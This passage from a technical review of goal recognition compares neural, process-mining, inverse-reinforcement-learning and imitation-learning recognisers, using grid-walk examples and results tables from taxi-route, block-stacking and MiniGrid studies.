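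GRNet also has trouble with very similar goals. On an older and smaller set of Satellite problems with such goals, it scored 84.5% with 70% of the plan visible, while the landmark recogniser scored 93.4%. Adding GRNet's scores to the landmark scores lowered the landmark recogniser's result to 88.1%.

### A prediction after every action

GRNet makes one prediction from a whole record of actions. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to follow an agent live with CLERNet, a system that makes a new prediction after each action.

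Each action needs a label during training, but many actions contribute to only part of the agent's goal, so the whole goal is often too broad a label. Suppose an agent wants B on A and D on C, and A starts on top of C. Picking up B helps with the first tower and has little to do with the second. CLERNet therefore follows causal links through the plan to find which parts of the goal each action supports. A causal link connects an action to a later action that depends on its effects.

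Lifting A off C supports both towers, because it lets A go on the table and clears C for D. Serina and colleagues tried two ways of labelling such actions. Cumulative labelling assigns both parts of the goal, while proximity labelling assigns only the part supported by the nearest linked action.

During recognition, CLERNet adds up the predictions made so far and uses the domain's rules to correct them. For example, once it predicts that B will be on A, it resets the score for "D on A" to zero, because the two blocks can't both be on A. It also gives a small bonus to facts that are true at the start.

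Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with GRNet and with a planner-based method that combines goal mirroring and landmarks. The table gives averages over six domains. "Settled" is the share of steps at which the recogniser ranked the true goal first and never changed its answer afterwards.

| Recogniser | True goal ranked first | Settled on true goal | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring with landmarks | 52.9% | 51.1% | 920 ms |
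| GRNet | 57.1% | 50.9% | 6 ms |
| CLERNet, cumulative labels | 59.4% | 54.8% | 6 ms |
| CLERNet, proximity labels | 59.8% | 56.0% | 6 ms |

Accuracy improves modestly, although mirroring with landmarks was still more accurate in the Satellite domain. Recognition is about 150 times as fast after roughly an hour of training on ordinary processors.

Serina and colleagues also tested GRAQL on block-stacking. On ten problems with five or six blocks and four candidate goals, GRAQL ranked the true goal first 82.9% of the time and CLERNet 48.8%. On ten problems with 8 to 11 blocks and 20 candidates, CLERNet again scored 48.8%, but GRAQL scored zero, even after an average of 74 minutes of training per problem, and more training episodes did not help. GRAQL's separate table for each goal can be much more accurate than CLERNet's general network, but only when the table is small enough to fill during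 training.

### Process models from event logs

Process mining can learn from traces without a neural network. Companies use it to reconstruct how work gets done from event logs, their software's records of each case. *Goal Recognition Using Off-The-Shelf Process Mining Techniques* (Polyvyanyy, Su and colleagues, 2020) applies it to goal recognition. An existing algorithm turns the traces for each goal into a process model, a kind of flow chart with precise rules about which step can come next. The model can include choices and loops, so it also allows some sequences that are not in the traces.

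To recognise a goal, the system aligns the observed actions with each model. An alignment matches as many steps as possible and leaves gaps where the two disagree. Suppose the park walker's recorded grocery trips all go north three times and then east three times, while the trips to work go east three times and then south three times. Today's record is east, east, north. This is its alignment with the model for work:

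| | Step | Step | Step | Step | Step | Step | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | East | East | – | – | – | – | North |
| Model for work | East | East | East | South | South | South | – |

The two moves east match, and the move north does not. The score does not penalise the model's remaining steps, because the walker may not have reached them yet. Nothing matches in the grocery model. Its moves east start from different cells, and each step's name includes its location.

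The mismatch becomes a weight:

ω(O, G) = φ + λᵐ × Σ i^δ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of leaving the i-th observed action unmatched, or 0 if it matches. The exponent δ makes recent mismatches count more, and m is the number of consecutive unmatched actions at the end of the alignment. The constant λ increases the penalty for such an ending, and φ reduces the differences between goals. With δ = 1, λ = 1.1, φ = 0 and a cost of 1 per unmatched action, the weight is 1.1 × 3 = 3.3 for work and 1.1³ × (1 + 2 + 3) = 8.0 for the grocery.

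The weights then replace plan costs in a formula like Masters and Sardina's:

P(G | O) ∝ exp(−β ω(O, G)), where β = 1 / (1 + the smallest weight)

This gives work a probability of 0.75. Ramírez and Geffner's method gave the grocery 0.81 on the same record, because it had no information about the park. Polyvyanyy and colleagues set φ to 50 in their experiments, which would still make work the most likely goal here but lower its probability to 0.52.

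The method can learn a habit but doesn't measure how strong it is. If the log included one grocery trip that began east, east, north, and the model kept it, the record would match the grocery model perfectly. With φ = 0, the grocery goal's probability would rise to 0.96, even if the other 99 trips went through the park. A similar problem appeared in experiments on a grid with six goals and complete traces, where raising the number of training traces from 10 to 1,000 increased recall from 0.96 to 1.00 but lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.86. Polyvyanyy and colleagues attribute the drop to wasteful routes that different goals share, and suggest that the system forget old traces.

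### Real logs, benchmarks and artificial arms

Polyvyanyy and colleagues also tested the method on real event logs, which few goal recognisers have faced. One collection records people's daily routines at home. The other two record how five Dutch municipalities handled applications for building and environmental permits. The system learned from 80% of the traces and tried to recognise the rest:

| Log | Precision and recall, 10% visible | Precision and recall, 50% visible | Precision and recall, 100% visible | Time at 100% |
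|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily routines | 0.47, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.74 | 0.65 s |
| Building permits | 0.29, 0.47 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.74, 0.77 | 18.3 s |
| Environmental permits | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.69 | 10.5 s |

However, the "goals" in these tests were the identities of the people or municipalities. The municipalities were all pursuing much the same goal, and the system had to work out which municipality it was observing. The results show that process models can tell real patterns of behaviour apart, but they don't show how well the models identify what someone wants.

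In block-stacking, where a domain model was available, the methods that used it did clearly better. With half the actions visible, process mining trained on 1,000 traces for each goal included the true goal in 72% of its answers, compared with 100% for landmarks and 97% for plan costs.

Su (2024), in *Evidence-Based Goal Recognition Using Process Mining Techniques*, reports a broader comparison, covering 15 domains at five levels of visibility. The table gives each recogniser's average rank out of five, where 1 is best:

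| Recogniser | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process mining | 4.24 | 4.53 | 3.52 | 1.44 |
| Landmarks | 3.55 | 2.17 | 3.75 | 2.03 |
| Plan costs, newer planner | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 4.24 |
| Plan costs, greedy planner | 2.39 | 3.23 | 2.56 | 4.64 |
| Linear programming | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 2.65 |

*Fast and accurate data-driven goal recognition using process mining techniques* (2023), which presents part of the same research, describes the method's accuracy as comparable with that of recognisers that need more knowledge. This is fair, as process mining ranked third in accuracy. But accuracy here includes correctly rejected goals, and Su tuned the system to maximise it. Process mining ranked last in both precision and recall. Its clear strengths are its speed and not needing a domain model.

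Process mining also needs less data than a neural network. Su compared it with an LSTM set up as Min and colleagues had recommended. With 10 training traces per goal, process mining had higher accuracy in 54 of the 75 combinations of domain and visibility. With 100 traces per goal, it had higher accuracy in only 25, although it still had higher recall in 64.

Su also applied the method to powered artificial arms for people who have lost an arm above the elbow. The system must infer which pose the wearer wants from muscle signals and body movements. These signals are continuous, so it first groups them into discrete events that a process model can use. Su tested the method on recorded data and in live use, and reports that it outperformed neural networks and linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical classifier. This is a more direct test of goal recognition than the permit logs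 because the labels are the poses that people intended.

### Unfamiliar behaviour

All these systems perform worse when the observed agent's behaviour differs from the training traces. Su describes a walker who takes a roundabout route and is close to the goal after seven steps. A planner-based recogniser would probably identify the goal, but process mining probably would not, because only the first step matches any recorded trip. On a 10-by-10 grid with nine goals and half of each trace visible, the recall of Polyvyanyy and colleagues' system fell from 0.96 to 0.80 when the test routes were more wasteful than the training routes.

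Su found that training on varied plans usually gave higher precision and accuracy than training on near-optimal ones, but lower recall and slower recognition. However, Amado and colleagues note in their survey of model-free methods that recognisers trained on plan traces often assume the agents behave optimally or at least rationally.

GRNet is more limited, because it can combine familiar facts into new goals but has no output for a fact missing from its training and no input for a new action. For example, a network trained with 22 blocks can't handle a 23rd. Process models can also become outdated if a road closes or an office changes its procedures. Su's adaptive version detects such changes and relearns the models, and a few well-timed updates were enough to keep performance high.

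When a recogniser makes a mistake, its user may want to know why. A process model makes the mistake fairly easy to explain, because the alignment shows exactly which actions did not fit. GRNet can show which facts it scored as likely, so a user could see that it chose a tower because of the score for "C on B", but it can't readily show how the observed actions led to that score.

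## Learning the agent's costs from past routes: inverse reinforcement learning

A process model of the park walker's trips is of little use once the park closes, because it contains the steps of each trip but not the reason for them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to estimate what the walker finds costly. A planner can then use these costs to predict how the walker would reach any destination, including ones not in the recordings. This hybrid method learns from demonstrations but still needs a map and a planner.

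Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same researchers, adds more detail and tests.

Ziebart and colleagues had good reason not to assume that drivers take the fastest route. They cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes, and 15 students changed their choice depending on conditions such as rush hour or snow.

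### Fitting costs to recorded trips

The model describes a route by its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of these features:

cost(route) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the amount of the first feature and θ₁ is its cost per unit. The probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost:

P(route | start, destination) = exp(−cost(route)) / Σ exp(−cost(route′))

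The sum runs over all routes from the same start to the same destination, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's formula counts only the lowest-cost route. The model also gives routes different probabilities than a Boltzmann policy does. Suppose three routes cost the same, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann policy gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a third.

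To fit the weights, the learner compares the feature totals in the recorded trips with the totals the model predicts for the same starts and destinations. If the model predicts too many miles of motorway, the learner raises the cost of motorways. It repeats this until the totals match.

Suppose the square north of home on the grid, (0,1), is a park, and nine out of ten recorded grocery trips go through it. For simplicity, we consider only routes of six moves. Ziebart and colleagues also limited the fitting to a set of reasonably good routes. Ten of the twenty routes to the grocery cross the park, so a model in which all squares cost the same predicts 0.5 park visits per trip, but the recordings average 0.9. The learner therefore lowers the park's cost, and its prediction matches the recordings when the park costs 2.2 less than an ordinary square. Each park route is then nine times as likely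 as each route that avoids the park.

Many different probability distributions over routes can match the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of motorway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by avoiding motorways and bridges on every trip except one, in which it circles for 136 miles. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most even distribution that matches the totals, which rules out such a model. The exponential formula above gives that distribution.

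### From a partial route to a destination

Suppose the observer has seen someone travel from A to B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each destination:

P(destination | A to B) ∝ P(destination) × Σ exp(−cost from B) / Σ exp(−cost from A)

The upper sum covers all routes from B to the destination, and the lower sum covers all routes from A to the destination. The cost of the path from A to B is the same for every destination, so it cancels out.

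A walker who starts with two moves east has not taken a route through the park. If each park route has a weight of nine and every other route a weight of one, the routes to the grocery have a total weight of 100. Four of them begin east, east, and none of those four crosses the park, so a shopper starts this way with probability 0.04. No six-move route to the workplace crosses the park, so all 20 have equal weight. Four of them begin east, east, so the probability for a commuter is 0.20. With equal priors, the workplace now has a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.50.

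The third move, north, is still evidence for the grocery. If an ordinary move costs 3, going north adds 6 to the cost of a commuter's trip, so the grocery's probability rises to about 0.98. The habit makes the first two moves misleading, but it doesn't outweigh a detour of that size.

The formula depends only on the start and the current position, so it gives the same answer whether or not the walker went through the park to reach (2,1). Masters and Sardina's recogniser has the same limitation. Here it comes from assuming that a person's costs don't depend on the destination, so a commuter likes the park as much as a shopper does. If the walker cares about the park only on grocery trips, the model needs separate weights for each destination.

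### Many costs fit the same behaviour

Recorded behaviour rarely identifies a single set of costs. In the extreme case, zero costs are consistent with anything an agent does, because they make every route optimal. Maximum entropy avoids this answer, because zero costs would make all routes equally likely and the resulting feature totals would not match the recorded ones. But it can't separate the costs of two features that always vary together.

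Perhaps the walker doesn't care about the park and dislikes a busy street on the square east of home. Every six-move grocery trip crosses exactly one of these two squares. Making the street 2.2 more expensive therefore gives every grocery route the same probability as making the park 2.2 cheaper. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about where the walker is going:

| Costs | P(east, east given grocery) | P(east, east given workplace) | Posterior for workplace |
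|---|---|---|---|
| All squares alike | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Park costs 2.2 less | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Busy street costs 2.2 more | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

If the walker dislikes the street, commuters avoid it too, and two moves east are again no evidence for either destination. Recordings of trips to work would show whether the street is the reason, since nine out of ten would start south if it were. More grocery trips of the same kind would not help. They also can't reveal the cost of an ordinary move, because every route in the example has six ordinary moves.

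### What the taxi drivers' routes revealed

Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving. They fitted the traces to a map with more than 300,000 road segments, divided them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. Each trip's endpoint serves as its goal label, so nobody had to label the trips by hand. Some of these endpoints may be wrong, because a taxi letting out a passenger can look much like one waiting at a long red light.

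The first model used 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, with one set of weights for all the drivers. When it was given the start and destination of 7,403 new trips, its most likely routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.7% for the best competing method of inverse reinforcement learning and 72.4% for the fastest routes. Most of the improvement over the fastest routes therefore came from learning costs by either method, and only about one point came from using the maximum-entropy model.

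The version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment. The separate features can capture a road's unrecorded advantages, but what the model learns from them about one road doesn't apply to others. The researchers also trained it on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, and it matched 82.6% of the distance.

Ziebart and colleagues tested destination prediction on 1,881 new trips, without giving the model a fixed list of candidates. They compared it with a Markov model, which counts how often drivers heading for each area took each turn, and with Predestination, an earlier system that divides the map into a grid and assumes that drivers cross it efficiently. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations, by the share of the trip seen. "Most likely" means that the method's prediction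 was its single most probable place, and "average" means that it was the probability-weighted average of all the possible places.

| Method | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, most likely | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, most likely | 7.98 | 7.74 | 6.10 | 5.42 | 4.59 | 4.24 |
| Predestination, average | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
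| Learned costs, most likely | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Learned costs, average | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

Learned costs give the smallest error early in the trip, but only when the prediction is an average of the possible destinations. That average can fall between two likely destinations, so a small error in kilometres doesn't mean the method has recognised the goal. When each method had to predict a single destination, learned costs did worst after 10% of the trip and best from 80% onwards. With a finer grid, Predestination's average error after 60% of the trip was 4.46 km, slightly lower than with learned costs.

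Ziebart and colleagues also ran a test closer to standard goal recognition, with five known destinations around the city. They report the accuracy only in a graph, which covers up to 40% of the route and has an accuracy axis running from 40 to 90%. They don't compare their method with any other on this test. Taxi drivers are hard to predict because they visit so many places, and the researchers expect destination prediction to be significantly easier for ordinary drivers.

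The method needs a map that shows where each action leads, features that capture what people care about, and recorded trips. If the map didn't mark the park, no weight on road length could explain the walker's habit. At recognition time, the system calculates the sums over routes for each candidate destination. It can build up these sums from one road segment to the next, without listing every route. Since all destinations share the same weights, one pass from the start and another from the current position can cover every destination on the map.

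### Pedestrians and blocked roads

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) apply the method to a robot that has to move among people. The robot learns the costs of features of the surroundings from people's past movements, predicts where a person will walk, and plans a path that balances its own travel time against disruption to pedestrians. The researchers state that learned costs let the predictions generalise to physical changes in the environment and to entirely different environments. However, the robot needs to predict the person's path, not necessarily identify their goal.

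In 2018, Zeng, Xu and colleagues applied the method to network interdiction, in which a defender with a limited budget blocks roads to delay an evader whose destination is unknown (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Human Behavior Modeling for Goal Recognition*). Volunteers played the evader on a simplified Chicago road network with 933 junctions, one starting point and three possible destinations.

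The system learns the evader's costs from recorded trips and calculates a policy for each destination. During the chase, a particle filter with 600 particles tracks the evader's destination and allows for a 1% chance that the destination changes at each step. The defender uses the resulting probabilities to choose which roads to block. The system then updates the map and recalculates the policies, so it predicts that the evader will go around the blocked roads.

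Zeng and colleagues tested the recogniser on 100 trips averaging about 21 steps. The evader changed destination during about 19% of them, and in the one example they describe in detail, the recogniser picked up the change quickly. The learned costs gave better precision, recall and F-scores than two sets of weights chosen by experts, and helped the defender delay the evader for longer. But the expert weights were weak baselines. One set gave the distance to the goal only a tenth of the weight of each map coordinate, and neither was equivalent to a planner that minimised distance alone.

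Zeng and colleagues suggest that their learned costs could extend to other maps, but they did not test this. It is doubtful because the costs use only three features, the distance to the goal and the evader's two map coordinates, with separate weights for each destination. A preference for the eastern side of Chicago may not apply in another city, and a new destination would need its own recordings.

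### Does a recogniser need to know the costs?

Amado and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't require learning the agent's rewards, and they cite Zeng and colleagues' recogniser as one that does so unnecessarily. But their own recogniser, GRAQL, also uses a reward, given only at the goal. It avoids learning the agent's preferences by assuming that the agent only wants to arrive soon. That works for agents who do, but it leaves the goals tied after the park walker's two moves east.

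The argument is more convincing for a policy copied from recorded trips, which can capture the park habit without estimating costs. If the map and destinations stay the same and there are plenty of recordings, an observer who knows how often the walker goes north gains nothing by also knowing why.

Learned costs remain useful when the goal or the map changes. Suppose a library opens at (−3,3). With the park discount, the model predicts that nine out of ten walks there will start through the park, even though nobody has recorded one. A policy copied only for the grocery makes no predictions about walks to the library. If the park closes, the planner can remove it from the map, while the copied policy will keep predicting moves into the park until someone collects new recordings.

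The taxi data support part of this reply. Ziebart and colleagues tested how well the Markov model, which copies past choices at each junction, predicted the next turn when given the destination. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% with the whole map treated as one destination to 73.1% with the map divided into 10,000 areas and 59.3% with 4 million, because most areas had few or no past trips to copy. A model using learned costs and the exact destination reached 91.0%, even without data on traffic or time of day. This is good evidence that costs carry over to rarely visited destinations. But the Markov model learned each junction separately, and a neural network that shares what it learns between similar roads might lose much less accuracy with smaller areas.

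Better predictions of turns also don't guarantee better goal recognition. Predestination learned no road costs, yet it located destinations about as well as the method with learned costs once 60% of the trip was visible. A rough estimate of how efficient a route is may be enough when the destinations lie in different directions. Learned costs should matter more when efficient routes to different destinations overlap, as they do for the park walker.

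There is less evidence about changed maps. Zeng and colleagues' system replanned after each blocked road, but they did not compare it with a copied policy. Elhadad and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because one of their 2026 recognisers uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and another copies recorded actions. However, they use the learned reward only to train a policy, not to plan during recognition. They also tested only with fixed environment dynamics, although a learned reward should help most when the dynamics change.

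## One imitation policy per goal: GRAIL

Like GRAQL and DRACO, GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) has one learner per candidate goal. But Elhadad and colleagues train each policy on recordings of agents pursuing that goal instead of by trial and error, so the policy learns the agents' habits and mistakes. The recorded runs don't have to be efficient or start from the same place, as long as they reflect how the observed agent behaves.

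### Comparing predicted and observed actions

During recognition, GRAIL gives each policy the observed states and compares the actions it predicts with the actions the agent took. The score is minus the mean squared difference:

score(G) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π_G(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here T is the number of observed actions, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared coordinate differences. GRAIL selects the goal whose score is highest, which means closest to zero. The calculation needs no planner or simulator.

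For continuous actions, this score ranks goals as Bayes' rule would with equal priors, provided that every policy's actions are normally distributed around its prediction with the same spread. The score therefore ignores how consistent the recorded agents were. A policy that predicts an average can also predict an action that nobody takes. For example, if shoppers go north half the time and east half the time, it predicts northeast.

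Discrete actions raise another problem, because the software has to code them as numbers. If "turn left" is 0, "turn right" is 1 and "move forward" is 2, mistaking a left turn for a forward move counts four times as much as mistaking a right turn for a forward move. Elhadad and colleagues say that the score suits both kinds of action, but they don't say how they number the discrete ones.

### What ten recorded trips can tell

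Suppose an observer has ten recorded trips to each destination on the grid. Nine of the trips to work start with two moves east, and the tenth starts south. One grocery trip starts with two moves east, and the other nine start north through the park. The calculation below uses likelihoods, not GRAIL's own score, to illustrate how demonstrations provide evidence.

With so few trips, an action that nobody took would get a probability of zero. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one imaginary example of each possible action. There are two sensible actions for each destination, so the probability that a shopper starts east is (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.17.

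| Observed move | Grocery trips that made it | Probability given grocery | Work trips that made it | Probability given workplace | Posterior for workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East from (0,0) | 1 of 10 | 0.17 | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| East from (1,0) | 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 9 of 9 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

With equal priors, the workplace has a probability of 0.87 after two moves east, while a recogniser based on route length leaves the goals tied. Nearly all the evidence comes from the first move, because everyone who started east kept going east.

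The third move, north, is a detour for a commuter, so the model with learned costs raised the grocery's probability to about 0.98. A table of copied moves contains no distances, so it cannot identify the detour. It records only that none of nine commuters went north from (2,0). Even if the one shopper who reached that cell went north, the workplace still has a probability of 0.65 after the third move, with smoothing over all four directions. With 100 trips per destination in the same proportions, the grocery would lead with 0.88.

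GRAIL's score leads to a different result again. If a move east is represented as (1,0) and a move north as (0,1), and each policy predicts the most common move in each cell, then after two moves east the grocery scores −1 and the workplace 0. If the nine commuters all continued east from (2,0), the move north brings both scores to −0.67, an exact tie.

### Cloning, GAIL and AIRL

Elhadad and colleagues test three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a recorded state with the action the agent took there, and training makes those actions as probable as possible:

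maximise Σ log π_G(a | s), over the recorded pairs (s, a)

All the examples come from the recordings, so cloning needs no environment to practise in.

Cloned policies can fail badly when they have to act. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that one mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts for T steps. With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, it can make up to 4 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.2 along the expert's route. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still gives this quadratic growth as the worst case. As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the states the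 learner reaches.

GRAIL largely avoids the problem because it never carries out a policy's actions. The observed agent determines which states come up, and these should resemble the demonstrations for its true goal but may not resemble those for other goals. For example, the grocery policy has to predict what a shopper would do two cells east of home, where only one recorded shopper went. A wrong prediction usually does no harm, because it lowers the score of a false goal, but a chance match with the agent's action raises that score.

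Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second network, the discriminator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeat three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces new trajectories.
2. The discriminator learns to tell these trajectories from the recorded ones.
3. The policy changes to make them harder to tell apart.

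If the policy starts east on half of its grocery trips but the recorded shopper does so on one in ten, the discriminator learns that an eastward start probably came from the policy. This feedback pushes the policy to start north more often. The aim is for the policy to visit each state, and take each action there, as often as the recorded agent does.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, while cloning never exceeded 60% on the humanoid task. But on Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning did very well with fewer demonstrations than GAIL needed. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from a reward.

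Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which learns a reward function along with the policy. Its discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the recordings:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The policy then trains on the reward f(s, a) − log π(a | s), where f is a learned function. At the end of training, exp f should equal the recorded agent's probability of taking the action. Suppose a recorded shopper starts north nine times out of ten and east otherwise, and exp f already equals these probabilities, but the policy still starts north and east equally often. The reward is then log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for north and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for east. Once the policy matches the recordings, both rewards are 0.

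Like GAIL, AIRL must run its policy in an environment throughout training. Since GRAIL uses only AIRL's policy, there is little reason to expect AIRL to recognise goals better than GAIL. Fu and colleagues found that the two imitated about equally well when the environment stayed the same. In GRAIL's grid tests with efficient and wasteful agents, GAIL scored higher than AIRL in all 18 conditions.

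### The park walk in MiniGrid

To test the park example, Elhadad and colleagues placed an agent facing east at (1,4) in a MiniGrid world, with one goal to the northeast at (7,1) and another to the southeast at (7,7). An obstacle stands halfway between the goals. Because turning counts as an action, the shortest route to either goal without the obstacle would be to go straight east and turn once. With the obstacle, the agent can reach the northeast goal in 11 actions whether it starts north or east.

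The experiment used ten generated trips per goal. Agents heading northeast always went north first, and agents heading southeast always went east first. When the first 20 to 40% of a trip was visible, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1-score of 1.0, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing between two goals.

GRAIL's perfect score is evidence that it can learn a habit, but the test is easy for any method that has seen the demonstrations. The first action alone separates the goals, because one group of agents turns left and the other moves forward. The test trips may also be exact copies of the training trips, because the start is fixed and the preference never varies.

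GRAQL's low score is harder to explain. Elhadad and colleagues attribute it to GRAQL's tables, which give both goals the same value when the agent starts east. But half the trips start north, which is a detour for an agent going southeast. A recogniser that considered only route length should get all of those right and return a tie for the rest, for an F1-score of about 0.8. The likely problem is that GRAQL's learners mostly practised routes that start east, so their values for a northward start may be poor. The gap of more than 0.5 that Elhadad and colleagues report between GRAIL and GRAQL is therefore partly due to how GRAQL was trained.

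### Wasteful and efficient agents

To make the behaviour suboptimal, Elhadad and colleagues added 180° turns before the agent's actions without changing its path. They used two, four or six candidate goals and gave the recognisers the first 10, 20 or 30% of each trip. The table gives average F1-scores over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Goals | Visible | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
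|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 (0.55–1.00) | 0.80 (0.57–0.93) | 0.57 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.48–0.59) |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 (0.76–0.98) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 (0.28–0.64) | 0.59 (0.42–0.76) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.48 (0.42–0.53) |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 (0.60–0.97) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.83 (0.81–0.86) | 0.80 (0.76–0.85) |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 (0.20–0.41) | 0.42 (0.34–0.50) | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) |
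| 6 | 30% | 0.57 (0.38–0.76) | 0.84 (0.71–0.96) | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) |

Cloning's clearest practical advantage over GRAQL is with six goals and 30% of the trip visible, where it scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even though the intervals overlap slightly. With two goals and 10% visible, GRAQL was slightly ahead of cloning and far ahead of GAIL and AIRL.

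The intervals for cloning and GRAQL overlap in seven of the nine conditions. In the other two, cloning has a perfect score, but the lack of overlap is doubtful. Elhadad and colleagues say they calculated the intervals from the t-distribution, which should make them symmetric around the average. Several intervals near 1 are not symmetric, and symmetric intervals for GRAQL would include 1.00 in both conditions.

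The much narrower intervals for GAIL and AIRL are also hard to interpret. The results for GRAQL and cloning look like averages of ten coarse scores. For example, seven scores of 1.00 and three of 0.33 would produce cloning's 0.80 with two goals, with exactly the same variation. GAIL's results vary far too little to be averages of this kind. The researchers may have tested GAIL and AIRL on more trips or averaged their results differently.

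With agents that took shortest paths, the order changed:

| Goals | Visible | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.80 (0.56–0.94) | 0.73 (0.49–0.90) | 0.71 (0.64–0.77) | 0.66 (0.58–0.74) |
| 2 | 30% | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.93 (0.76–1.00) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
| 4 | 10% | 0.72 (0.51–0.84) | 0.63 (0.45–0.78) | 0.64 (0.57–0.71) | 0.60 (0.54–0.67) |
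| 4 | 30% | 0.97 (0.88–0.99) | 0.93 (0.82–1.00) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.93 (0.89–0.98) |
| 6 | 10% | 0.51 (0.39–0.63) | 0.37 (0.23–0.51) | 0.58 (0.51–0.65) | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) |
| 6 | 30% | 0.87 (0.76–0.95) | 0.79 (0.69–0.88) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) |

GRAQL had the highest average with two and four goals at every level of visibility, and GAIL had the highest with six. Cloning scored lower than GRAQL throughout. Most of these differences are small compared with the intervals, so the table doesn't show which method is best for efficient agents.

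Across the two tables, with six goals and 30% of the behaviour visible, GRAQL's score fell from 0.87 with efficient agents to 0.57 with wasteful ones, while cloning's rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Unlike GRAQL, cloning was trained on trips that included the extra turns. GAIL was also trained on such trips, yet its score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so suitable demonstrations are not always enough.

### Recognising an arm's target from 2% of its movement

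In the robot-arm test, Elhadad and colleagues compared GRAIL with DRACO on PandaReach, a reaching task for a simulated Panda arm. There were four candidate targets, and the recognisers were given only 2% of each trajectory. Some movements were efficient, and others had random errors added to each action. The errors were either Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3, or uniform, up to 0.1 or 0.3 in either direction.

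Elhadad and colleagues report that cloning did best at every noise level and that GAIL held up well as the noise increased, while AIRL and DRACO lagged behind. GRAIL's largest gain over DRACO was about 0.4 in F1-score. The paper is inconsistent about movements without noise. In the introduction, they state that GRAIL matches or only slightly trails recognition based on reinforcement learning, but in the results section they state that all three versions of GRAIL beat DRACO by a wide margin. Both statements also appear in the published conference version. The result with noisy movements is therefore safer to cite.

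The length of an episode may help explain how 2% of a movement can be enough to recognise its goal. An episode lasts 50 steps in *panda-gym*, the software that provides the task (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021). If GRAIL's tests kept that length, 2% of an episode is a single action. *SPRINQL* (2024) notes that an expert can finish these tasks after several steps, so much of a 50-step episode can come after the arm has arrived.

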